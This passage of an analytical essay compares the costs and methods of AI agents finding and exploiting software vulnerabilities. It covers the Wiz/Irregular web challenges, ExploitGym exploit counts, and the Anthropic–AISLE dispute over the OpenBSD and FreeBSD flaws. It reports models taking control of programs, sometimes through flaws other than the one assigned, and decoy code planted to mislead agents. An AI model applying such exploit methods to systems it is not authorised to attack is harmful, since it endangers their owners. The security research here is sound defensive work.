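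Inexperience probably also hurt results in the depth-first weeks. The novices ran out of useful things to do early and reported more frustration and doubt. Experts can do better with a single target. Nosco and colleagues mention that Google's researchers found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser in a year of such work. They propose using both strategies in order, with novices and fuzzers covering many programs first and experts then studying the programs that proved difficult.

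### One website or a whole domain

AI agents did worse with a wider search in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a study by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular. The companies built ten websites, each with one flaw modelled on a real incident and a hidden string that an agent could retrieve only by exploiting that flaw. They tested three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

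In the narrow version, an agent received one website and an instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Nobody told the agent where to look or what kind of flaw to expect, so the search was undirected within the site. All three models solved the same nine challenges. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success, counting failed runs, and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

In the wide version, agents received the domain that hosted all the websites and had to decide where to concentrate. A run often found several of the hidden strings, but the agents no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Wiz Research and Irregular explain that the agents jumped between sites, tested for superficial problems and seldom followed through on a promising lead. An experienced human tester, by contrast, narrowed the search when something looked interesting.

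Every site had a flaw, which may not be true of real domains. A narrow run could therefore never be spent on a site without flaws, whereas someone who tests a company's sites one at a time has to test those too. Wide runs would also waste effort on flawless sites, and whether they would waste more or less than narrow runs depends on how quickly the agents gave up. The companies don't report how many wide runs they made or how many challenges those runs solved, so we don't know how much success dropped. The result may also be out of date, since the 45 agents ran on a much newer model and found more per token than agents with assigned places.

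The extra cost was small in absolute terms. Wide runs cost $1 to $10 per success, while the real flaws behind seven of the nine solved challenges had earned bounties of $2,000 to $27,500. A defender might reasonably pay the higher price to avoid deciding which site to test.

Narrow instructions also caused failures. In the one challenge that no model solved, the flaw depended on information in public code repositories outside the website, but the agents kept attacking the website directly. Wiz also used an agent to investigate a real break-in and gave it three locations on a server that an initial scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, trying several kinds of attack on those locations, and found nothing. A human investigator then started again with a much longer list of possible locations and found the exposed page, which was not among the original three, in about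 five minutes.

### Reading every file

In a test reported in July 2026, the AI model with the least freedom did best. Eddie Zhang, writing for the security firm Project Black, tried several AI tools on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program that organisations use to keep track of their network addresses. Nobody had published anything about the flaw at the time, so the models could not have learned about it in training. PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches web security, summarises the results:

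- Semgrep, a conventional scanner that looks for known patterns in code, missed the flaw.
- Strix, an agent that directs its own search, missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens.
- The leading commercial models found it only some of the time.
- A model running on local hardware, in a simple set-up that went through the program file by file, found it every time.

Almost every model, not just the local one, recognised the flaw when the review reached the right file, so the methods differed mainly in whether they reached that file. Similarly, in AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, small models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis once someone had isolated the relevant code for them.

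Reading everything took 120 million tokens, twice what Strix used. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, prices about 10 million tokens at $150 with Anthropic's Opus models and $30 with its smaller Sonnet models. At those rates, the full review would have cost roughly $1,800 with Opus or $360 with Sonnet in the cloud. On local hardware it uses mostly electricity and time, which is why PentesterLab thinks the method suits teams with many small programs to check.

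The test involved a single flaw, and the set-ups differed in more than how much freedom they allowed. Strix might have found the flaw with another 60 million tokens. A file-by-file review also suits mistakes that are visible within one file, and could miss those that appear only when two distant parts of a program interact. The success rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every file would also find the flaw every time. The flaw was minor. CVE Program's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), its entry in the official catalogue of published vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 2.3 out of 10 and notes that the feature it depends on is off by default.

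The local set-up also found a previously unknown vulnerability within eight hours when Zhang later ran it on another program, myVesta.

### Scope, coverage and freedom to wander

Wiz and Irregular's test and Zhang's test changed different things, which may explain why the first seems at first to favour narrow search and the second broad search. Scope is how much software the searcher may examine, coverage is how much of that software it examines carefully, and freedom to wander is its ability to decide what to look at next.

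Wiz and Irregular changed the scope and let the agents wander in both versions. Zhang's tools all had the same scope, one whole program, but some could wander and the local set-up could not. In both tests, wandering over a large scope seems to have produced poor coverage. Coverage can be improved by narrowing the scope, which leaves less to cover, or by setting a fixed order that makes the searcher cover everything. Sending a separate agent to each site in Wiz and Irregular's domain would do both, and would cover all ten sites at the lower price of the narrow search.

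Undirected search is especially inefficient when a program contains plausible false leads. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a defence that adds such leads to a program's code, modelled on published vulnerabilities. With the same budgets, agents found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer of the real vulnerabilities because they spent their effort checking the planted ones. The effect is presumably smaller in ordinary programs, which nobody designed to mislead.

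PentesterLab also describes a bug-bounty bot whose first version would test a few things, accept the first plausible explanation and move on. It already had plenty of instructions, and adding more did not help. An agent that works this way may search many places without examining any of them properly.

Undirected search also has benefits, since the 45 agents found many flaws in places where nobody had thought to send them. Many agents searching in different directions can together cover more than one agent with a limited memory can. Letting a strong model choose where to search may also work better than following a fixed order. SRLabs' *beyond fable* reports that its most effective arrangement used a leading commercial model to plan the review and a local model to read the source code. The commercial model planned from a list of files and similar information, without seeing the code.

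Covering more code does not guarantee finding more flaws. *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (2026) studied fuzzers on smart contracts, small programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It compared an even split of the budget with rules that shifted effort during the search towards wherever it had been most productive. At one budget, the best rule reached 14.4% more code than the even split but did not produce more reports of possible vulnerabilities. The paper also tested five signals as predictors of where the next report would come from. They scored between 0.32 and 0.51 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and one rule based on such a signal did about 50% worse than the even split.

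### How much depends on the agent's set-up

The set-up around a model can matter more than the scope of the search. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) studied 200 runs on ten real programs. Each agent received a program and one entry point, but no description of the flaw, and had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program. Three of the four agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of them, OpenCode, succeeded on all ten programs for a total of $8.58. Another, Cybench, succeeded on five for $49.34. OpenCode cost $0.86 per success and Cybench cost $9.87, more than eleven times as much.

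In Wiz and Irregular's test, a wide scope worsened results by a factor of at most 2.5. Differences between agents could easily produce a gap that small. Wiz and Irregular avoided this problem by using one set-up throughout, but Zhang's comparison did not. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench repeats work because it loses useful information when it shortens its own history. They ran each combination only once, so some of the gap may be due to luck.

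Their study also tested an add-on that analysed a file and, as guidance, gave the agent a ranked list of guesses about what might be wrong there, as an expert might.

| Agent | Success alone | Success with ranked guesses | Cost alone | Cost with ranked guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 80% | 100% | $21.43 | $24.75 |
| OpenCode | 100% | 100% | $8.58 | $10.12 |
| Cybench | 50% | 20% | $49.34 | $26.06 |
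| EnIGMA | 50% | 50% | $21.06 | $21.00 |

The guesses helped one agent, hurt another, and otherwise made little difference except to raise OpenCode's cost. Each row covers ten programs, so a change of two or three successes is weak evidence, but the guesses clearly did not produce the large, reliable gain we would expect if the argument for targeting were right. Guidance from an expert might work better than these automatic guesses.

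### From a known flaw to a working exploit

All these experiments mainly measure how well models find flaws. Other tests give the model a flaw and measure what it can build from it, which is the later part of targeted exploit development. The latest models have improved faster at this than at finding flaws. In the Firefox test, for instance, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 built two.

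*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on two academic tests of this kind. One of them, *ExploitBench* (Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, 2026), uses 41 fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the fix, which shows where the flaw is. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only recent ones could do more. Mythos Preview gained complete control of the engine's process in 21 of the 41 cases. The next best result was two cases, and that required a private set-up.

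*ExploitGym* (2026) is larger, with 898 known flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model receives a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit. In the main version, the organisers switch off some of the usual defences. Mythos Preview built exploits for 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15.

Those counts include only exploits that used the flaw the model had been given. Models sometimes got in through a different flaw in the same program, and including these cases raises Mythos Preview's total to 226 and Opus 4.6's to 36. Nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successes therefore came through a flaw other than the one named in the task. For an attacker who only wants to get into the program, all 226 count, so freedom to choose the flaw increases Mythos Preview's successes by 44%.

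Agents now often succeed at the previous step, making a known flaw cause a crash. *ExploitBench* cites a top score of 20% on CyberGym, an earlier benchmark that asked agents to do this for 1,507 vulnerabilities. Lu and Chen also took their programs from CyberGym. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that by November 2026, an agent running the model GLM-5.3 succeeded on 84.5% of CyberGym's tasks.

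### Stages and rivals

Broad search and targeted development are successive stages here, and progress in the second makes the first more valuable to someone who wants exploits, because each exploit takes fewer flaws. At *ExploitGym*'s rates, Mythos Preview produces one exploit for about every six flaws, and Opus 4.6 one for about every 60. Suppose, with invented prices, that finding a flaw costs $200 and trying to exploit it costs $50 with either model. An exploit then costs about $1,400 with Mythos Preview and $15,000 with Opus 4.6.

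Some searches already combine the two stages. Carlini and colleagues regularly run a model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst crash from each run. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, two to four times as many as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the middle grade. Ten in roughly 7,000 runs is a low rate, but nobody had to pick those programs in advance.

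SCONE-bench, another of Anthropic's tests, also requires models to both find and exploit flaws, but scores them by the money they could have taken. The targets are 12 smart contracts that attackers robbed in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model that Cheng and colleagues tested. Much of its lead came from being the only model to break all 12 contracts. When a few targets hold most of the money, one difficult success can be worth more than many easy ones, which a count of flaws would not show.

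When finding flaws and exploiting them share a budget, money spent on finding more flaws can't also pay for longer attempts to exploit the ones already found. A buyer who needs an exploit for one particular program also has to choose between having agents search the whole program and sending them to the part an expert suspects.

No published experiment compares broad and narrow search fairly. A fair test would use one model in one set-up and give each method the same programs and the same total budget, counting failed runs and the experts' time. Some agents would search where experts sent them, some would choose for themselves, and some would work through the code in a fixed order, to separate the effects of expertise, freedom and coverage. Some of the programs would have no known flaw, and each method would be scored on working exploits, or at least on flaws weighted by severity. The smart-contract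 study comes closest to equal budgets, but it used fuzzers and had no experts. The 45-agent experiment used real code and a strong model, but one method had four times as many tokens as the other.

| Searcher | Scope | Outcome | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams of six people (Nosco and colleagues) | Two programs, or about 1,000 | About 3 or 4 bugs per team, against 31 or 44 | Four working days per team for each strategy | The larger pool held more bugs, and nobody scored their severity |
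| Agents on 2025 models (Wiz Research and Irregular) | One website, or the whole domain | Nine of ten challenges, against fewer | Under $10 per success; 2 to 2.5 times as much with the wide scope | Every website held a flaw |
| Strix, or a local model reading every file (Zhang, in PentesterLab) | One whole program | Missed the flaw, against found it every time | 60 million tokens, against 120 million | One minor flaw, different set-ups |
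| Fuzzers (*Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing*) | Even split, or effort moved by feedback | Up to 14.4% more code reached, no gain in reports | Equal budgets | No agents and no experts |
| Three agents on one model (Lu and Chen) | One entry point in each of ten programs | Five to ten successes | $8.58 to $49.34 for all ten | One run per combination |
| Mythos Preview (Cheng and colleagues) | One known flaw at a time | 157 exploits from 898 flaws | Two hours per attempt | Somebody else had found the flaws, and some defences were off |
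| Mythos Preview (Carlini and colleagues) | About 7,000 entry points | Full control of ten programs | One run per entry point | No narrow search for comparison |

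## The dispute over whether a cheaper method was shown

Saying that a search cost too much implies that a cheaper method would have found the same thing. AISLE made a claim close to this within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and other companies and researchers soon joined the dispute. Most of them argued over the same few vulnerabilities, so we can compare what each tester knew beforehand and what each price covered.

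### Three prices for one search

The best-known find that Carlini and colleagues described was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine over the network. About a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50.

The $20,000 search cost covers all runs, including those that found nothing, while the $50 winning-run cost covers only the run that succeeded. Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed. An average run cost about $20, so $50 would have paid for two. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, two runs have a 0.2% chance of finding it.

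Each agent started from a different file, so $50 is closer to what the search would cost someone who already knew which file to examine. That figure also assumes that a run on the right file always succeeds. If only one in five does, the average cost per success is $250.

Dividing the $20,000 total by the number of findings gives a third price. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost about $500. This average treats the 27-year-old flaw, the most critical that Anthropic found in OpenBSD, as worth no more than any other finding, while charging the full $20,000 to that flaw assigns no value to the rest.

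The $20,000 also doesn't reliably predict the cost of a second search. Suppose all thousand runs had the same chance of finding the flaw and exactly one found it. The 95% confidence interval for that chance is then about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the average cost of finding the flaw again could be from $3,600 to $790,000. Runs that start from different files don't have equal chances, but one success is weak evidence about cost whatever we assume about those chances.

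Anthropic gave similar figures for FFmpeg, a video-decoding program that is among the world's most thoroughly tested. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. One was 16 years old, which Anthropic did not rate critical and thought would be hard to exploit. Anthropic did not publish the cost of finding the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that became the centre of the dispute. It reported only that the model had scanned hundreds of files over several hours.

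In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the code-scanning company's founder points out that the $20,000 covers only the cost of running the model, not the time people spent on analysis.

### Eight models and one function

AISLE gave small, cheap models the code that contained the showcased flaws. For the FreeBSD flaw, each of eight models received only the vulnerable function and some background, such as the fact that it handles network data. The models had no tools, and each gave a single answer. All eight found the flaw and rated it as high or critical. The smallest model had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

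This argument is strong if most of the cost of finding a flaw comes from recognising it. A model that costs almost nothing can recognise this flaw when given the right code. An ordinary program can split an operating system's code into pieces and give the model each one in turn, so nobody has to know where the flaw is. Anthropic's procedure also distributes the code file by file. On this view, buyers of an expensive model pay for intelligence that most of the work does not need.

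AISLE already knew which function held the flaw. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. AISLE accepts this limitation and describes its results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan.

The small models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw. One of the eight, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, a second worked out part of it, and another called the code robust. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, notes that AISLE had also given the models part of the answer by asking them to consider what happens when certain numbers wrap around.

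antirez recommends trying GPT-OSS-120b on this flaw to see that weak models do not understand it, which contradicts AISLE's top mark for the same model. AISLE graded one answer per model, and antirez does not give a number of trials, so neither result shows how often the model gets it right.

### The repaired function

After a reader found that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, AISLE added another test on 9 April. It ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and the repaired versions.

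| Model | Reported a flaw in the vulnerable version | Reported a flaw in the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models correctly identified the vulnerable version in all 18 runs but misjudged the repaired version in 12 of 18. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight in the original test.

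Suppose one function in 1,000 contains a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. A reviewer would have to read about 667 flagged functions to find one flaw, instead of 1,000 without the model. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code may well be lower, because the repaired function still looks much like the flawed one and AISLE's question encouraged the models to find something.

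GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes here, but three correct answers are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 63%. It also failed another of AISLE's tests, which used a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but is not. Several small models did better on that test than most of the expensive ones. No model passed every test, so a buyer trying to save money would not have known beforehand which cheap model to choose. Quoting the price of whichever model did best on a known flaw relies on the same kind of hindsight as the $50 figure.

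AISLE replied that this is why a model needs a system around it to filter out mistakes. That is reasonable, but the price of a working search would then have to include the cost of the filter, so the eight-out-of-eight result does not establish that price.

### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight trials for each combination. The models first received the whole file containing the flaw, then only the function. The table gives the number of trials in which the three leading commercial models named the right function as their main finding.

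| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The models did far better when given only the relevant function than when given the whole file, even though the whole-file test had already narrowed the search to the right file. Naming the right function is also easy for a model that has seen only one. For the OpenBSD function, only one of the 16 successes included all three parts of the explanation.

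Semgrep's scoring was strict, however. In seven of eight trials with the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 first suggested the wrong function and then named the right one. Semgrep did not count these trials as finding the flaw, but someone who read the whole answer would have learned where the flaw was.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports better results from whole files. Vidoc, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, had the model divide the file into chunks and gave each chunk to a separate agent, which could also read the rest of the program. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in three of three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw.

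Opus 4.6 scored 0 of 8 on the OpenBSD file in Semgrep's test and 3 of 3 in Vidoc's. If the two set-ups were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This supports AISLE's view that the system around a model matters a great deal. But the choice of model matters too, because GPT-5.4 failed in Vidoc's set-up, and Opus 4.6 is much more expensive than the models AISLE recommends.

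Vidoc reports that scanning a file cost less than $30. Like Anthropic's $50, this covers only a search in the right place, because Vidoc chose the file from the published answer. At $30 a file, scanning a thousand files would cost $30,000, more than Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. The true cost could be much lower, since Vidoc gives only an upper limit. Vidoc also doesn't count the false findings from the other chunks, and the FreeBSD file alone had 42.

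The programmer who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998 ran the replication that drew on the most prior knowledge. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes how the programmer pointed agents at that code. One running Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading but could not demonstrate it. Opus 4.6, with "some manual steering", then produced a demonstration that crashed a real system. The quoted price of $30 to $150 per investigation does not include the programmer's time or knowledge.

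### The scan of the FreeBSD kernel

Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, answered the main objection by scanning a whole kernel without choosing the function or the file. He first tested the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times. The scanner detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in the repaired version in one of 18.

Three of those models had also taken AISLE's earlier test on the isolated function. With the scanner's filter, their false alarms fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, and their detections from nine in nine to six in nine. Part of the drop in detections may come from giving the models a whole file rather than from the filter. Fort checked only for reports of this flaw, so false alarms about other parts of the file did not count.

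The full scan used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, and took ten hours to read the kernel's roughly 35,000 files, which contain 7.5 million lines of code. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 suspected flaws with the highest confidence ratings from the scanner. Some were real, though he doesn't give an exact count.

Two of the bugs were in the same part of FreeBSD's file server as Mythos Preview's flaw. Fort calls both confirmed, but the public exchange shows less agreement. On 12 April, Macklem (2026), who maintains that code, was ready to credit Fort for the first fix, which applied a 2017 correction that the code had never received. Fort had only just proposed a fix for the second bug. He also demonstrated a third bug, a memory error that had been in the networking code for about 26 years, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating its severity. He scanned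 the OpenBSD kernel too and reported several candidate bugs, but did not claim to have found the 27-year-old flaw again.

This scan is much better evidence than the test on one function. The scanner was not given specific places to look, the bugs were new, and FreeBSD's developers examined some of them. It shows that a very cheap model can find real bugs in a heavily studied kernel.

The scan does not show that the cheap model would have found Mythos Preview's flaw, because FreeBSD had already repaired it in March. Fort argues that the model would have found it, since the scanner treats each file separately and had detected the flaw in the rehearsal. But GPT-5.4 nano missed the flaw in one of the three rehearsal runs. The rehearsal also did not test whether the flaw would have ranked among the 30 or 40 suspects that Fort reviewed, out of the hundreds in a full scan.

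Fort also ran six models on the file containing the 26-year-old bug, and each detected it in at least two of three runs. This result is less impressive because he chose a bug that the small model had already found. A fairer sample would include bugs that model had missed.

The total of under $100 covers only model fees. It leaves out Fort's review of the candidates and the work of writing and tuning the scanner and answering the reports. It also leaves out any review of the hundreds of suspected flaws that Fort didn't read, some of which may be real.

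| Test | What the testers supplied | Same flaws as Mythos Preview's? | Who checked | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE: isolated code | The function, with hints | Yes | AISLE, against the published answer | One per model, later three |
| Semgrep: file and function | The file, then the function | Yes | Semgrep, against the published answer | Eight per model and task |
| Vidoc: file in chunks | The file | Yes | Vidoc, against the published answer | Three per model and flaw |
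| Fort: rehearsal | The file and the type of flaw | Yes, FreeBSD only | Fort, against the published answer | Three per model and version |
| Fort: FreeBSD scan | The type of flaw | No, new bugs | Fort, then FreeBSD's developers for some | One scan |

### Later comparisons

Fort's later *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counted three FreeBSD security advisories each for AISLE and Anthropic in the spring of 2026. These are firmer evidence than the pending results of the kernel scan, because an advisory is a public notice of a confirmed vulnerability. One of the three flaws AISLE found let an attacker on the same local network take control of a machine.

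However, AISLE's commercial system found those flaws on 13 April, not the scan that cost under $100. AISLE says its researchers confirmed the security impact, and one of them, Joshua Rogers, then built demonstrations and reported the flaws. AISLE published no cost for that search. With three advisories each, the two companies may have had similar success, but this does not show that AISLE's search cost less.

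Epoch AI was more cautious in June. It said it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and thought the model's advantage was more likely to lie in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Tests that count only detections would not measure that advantage. An experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow, described in the penetration tester's essay, has the same problem. Small models found the same new flaws as large ones when they had several attempts, but LiveOverflow did not measure false alarms.

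Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a set of known flaws that let one user of a website open another user's records. Mythos placed in the upper half on precision, the share of its reports that were real, but 15th out of 17 on recall, the share of the known flaws that it found. A model that anyone can download scored higher on both measures and cost $4.29 a run.

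Semgrep's comparison comes closer than the earlier tests to showing that a cheaper method works as well, because all the models searched for the same flaws and false alarms counted against them. But Semgrep scored Mythos with an AI judge and the other models by fixed rules. Mythos also ran inside a product set up to look for many types of flaw, while the comparison covered only one.

### What each company has to gain

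Anthropic sells access to its models, and impressive results help justify both a high price and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Critics also suspected another motive for the restriction, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. But Anthropic itself attached the warning about hindsight to the $50 figure, which it could have advertised alone.

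AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities and can run on many models, so it benefits if buyers believe that the system matters more than the model. In October 2026 it announced that it was joining Cohere, which develops AI models. Schneier called Mythos marketing hype and cited AISLE's research as evidence. According to the penetration tester's essay, he apparently advises AISLE.

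Semgrep and Vidoc sell competing security products, and each concluded that models work best inside the kind of system it sells. This doesn't make their results wrong, but the developers of FreeBSD and OpenBSD are better placed to confirm that a flaw is real because they don't profit from either answer. However, they can't confirm how much the flaw cost to find.

AISLE published the models' full answers and the scanner's code, so outsiders can repeat its tests. Anthropic published only rounded totals for its searches, and nobody outside the company can check how many of the thousand runs found anything.

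### A cheaper model for an equally broad search

Fort puts the difference in cost at more than a hundredfold. He compares the cost of detecting the FreeBSD flaw with GPT-5.4 nano to a price "in the tens of thousands of dollars" that he attributes to Anthropic's report. But Anthropic's $20,000 figure was for OpenBSD, and its report gave no price for FreeBSD. Anthropic's search of FreeBSD also produced a working exploit, which Fort's scanner is not meant to do.

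A comparison of token prices is more informative. Fort guessed that Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* gives the same prices for Anthropic's partners once they have used up their free credits. GPT-5.4 nano's prices are 125 times lower for tokens read and 100 times lower for tokens written. If nearly all of Fort's $100 went on GPT-5.4 nano, the same number of tokens would have cost $10,000 to $12,500 with Mythos Preview.

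That is more than half of what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the cost difference comes from the price per token, and that both companies had their models read a great deal of code. AISLE's cheaper method is also a broad search, even broader than Anthropic's in that it reads every source file.

Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, compares the choice to looking for lost keys in an enormous building, either by hiring a genius who guesses where they are or by sending a hundred competent people to check every room. Fort prefers the hundred people, but Anthropic also ran about a thousand agents over OpenBSD. The two companies disagree much more about how capable each agent has to be than about whether to use many of them.

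Neither company tested whether an expert who doesn't know where the flaw is could find it for less than a broad search costs, by picking one component and examining it closely. Every tester who went straight to the right file or function had read Anthropic's report first. Their low costs cover only finding a flaw again after someone else has paid for the original search.

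## Judging efficiency when the best strategy is unknown

People on the two sides of the dispute over Mythos Preview often meant different things by "efficient". Someone who calls a search efficient may mean that it was worth its price, that it beat the known alternatives, or that it was near the best possible. A critic usually means that a better method exists, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

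| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The search was worth its price | The cost of all runs, and a value for what they found |
| It beat the known alternatives | A trial of each alternative on the same task |
| It was near the best possible | A lower bound, meaning a proof that no strategy can cost less than some amount |
| A better method exists | One method that does better in a fair test |

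Suppose a defender spends $20,000 to find a flaw it values at $50,000, and the only other known method would have cost $30,000. The search was worth the money and beat the known alternative. It was still far from the best possible if an untried method could have found the flaw for $500. A search can also be near the best possible and still cost more than the flaw is worth, for instance if it costs $20,000, no method could cost less than $19,000, and the flaw is worth $5,000.

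Someone who happens to open the right file first will find a flaw for less money than someone who has to search for it. It is therefore trivial to say that a better strategy exists, unless "strategy" means a rule that the searcher could have chosen without knowing where the flaw was. The $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw does not meet that definition.

Proving that no better method exists is much harder, because it requires a lower bound that covers every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of. Such bounds exist for simple puzzles. For example, if a coin is equally likely to be in any of 35,000 boxes, and opening one box reveals nothing about the others, every strategy requires opening at least 17,500 boxes on average. But reading one file of a program reveals a lot about the others, such as which functions they contain and their programmers' habits, and nobody knows how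 few files a sufficiently clever reader would need. No general method can answer even the narrower question of whether a fuzzer can reach a given piece of code, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage*.

Mathematicians can prove that a better method exists without knowing the best one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a number of steps proportional to *n*^2.81, which proves that the standard method is not the best for large tables. In 2002 nobody knew whether a method with about *n*² log *n* steps existed. Every method has to read all the entries, so the number of steps can't grow more slowly than *n*², but for *n* = 1,000, *n*² is about 270 times smaller than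 *n*^2.81. Hutter adds that the cleverer method has such a large constant factor that the standard one is faster for every table size that occurs in practice, so proving that a better method exists doesn't show that using it would save money.

### Coming close to an unknown best method

Some methods are proven to perform within a certain factor of the best method, even though nobody knows what the best method is. Leonid Levin's universal search applies to problems where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It runs all possible programs at once and stops when one produces a solution that passes the check. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time. If a program of *l* bits finds and checks a solution in time *t*, Levin's search takes at most 2^*l* × *t*.

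A simpler version runs the programs in a list, giving program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. Program 3 therefore gets one step in eight, and the procedure takes about eight times as long as program 3 would alone.

The factor 2^*l* does not grow with the size of the problem, so computer scientists call it a constant. It is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is as long as roughly 13 characters of text. *The New AI* acknowledges that the constant "may be huge". A program written with hindsight can contain the answer and run almost instantly, but it must be at least as long as the answer. Because of the factor, Levin's search therefore takes about as long to reach that program as it would take to guess the answer.

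Hutter's own method reduces the factor to 5 and works for any well-defined problem, but it adds a fixed delay that Hutter calls "tremendous". The method doesn't help with poorly specified problems, such as finding "something dangerous" in a program when nobody has defined what counts as dangerous.

The same idea is more useful with a short list of methods. Someone who runs five methods side by side with equal resources, and stops at the first success, uses at most five times the resources that the best method would have needed alone. They don't have to know which method is best. This guarantee also depends on a good verifier, and it does not cover methods that are not on the list.

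Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) studied a narrower problem, in which a single method takes a random amount of time and the searcher has to decide when to give up and start again. Suppose a run succeeds after exactly one hour 10% of the time and otherwise never. Someone who never restarts may wait forever, but someone who restarts after each hour succeeds after ten hours on average. In general, if *T* is the time a run would take, the best time limit α is the one that minimises

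E[min(*T*, α)] / P(*T* ≤ α),

the average time spent on a run divided by its chance of success. When AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as they raised the limit on attempts, they were observing this trade-off.

Finding the best limit this way requires knowing how long runs take. Luby and colleagues found a schedule that works without this knowledge. Its time limits begin 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8. Over these 15 runs, each of the limits 1, 2, 4 and 8 gets eight units of time, so whichever is best gets a quarter of the total. The number of different limits grows only with the logarithm of the total time, so not knowing the best limit lengthens the search by at most a logarithmic factor.

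*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (Scaman, 2023) gives the exact guarantee that if the best schedule takes ℓ on average, the universal one takes at most 192ℓ(log₂ ℓ + 5). Luby and colleagues also proved that any fixed schedule will, in some cases, take at least ℓ log₂ ℓ / 8. For ℓ = 1,000, the guarantee allows about 2,900 times the best possible time, while the lower bound shows only that no fixed schedule can always stay below about 1.25 times.

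Luby and colleagues proved their schedule optimal in one sense, but their lower bound restricts only guarantees that depend on ℓ alone. Scaman improved on their schedule with one that also accounts for how running times vary. If every run takes the same time, for example, Scaman's schedule needs at most 23 times that long, with no logarithmic factor. Both results assume that runs are independent, which is often untrue of agents built on the same model.

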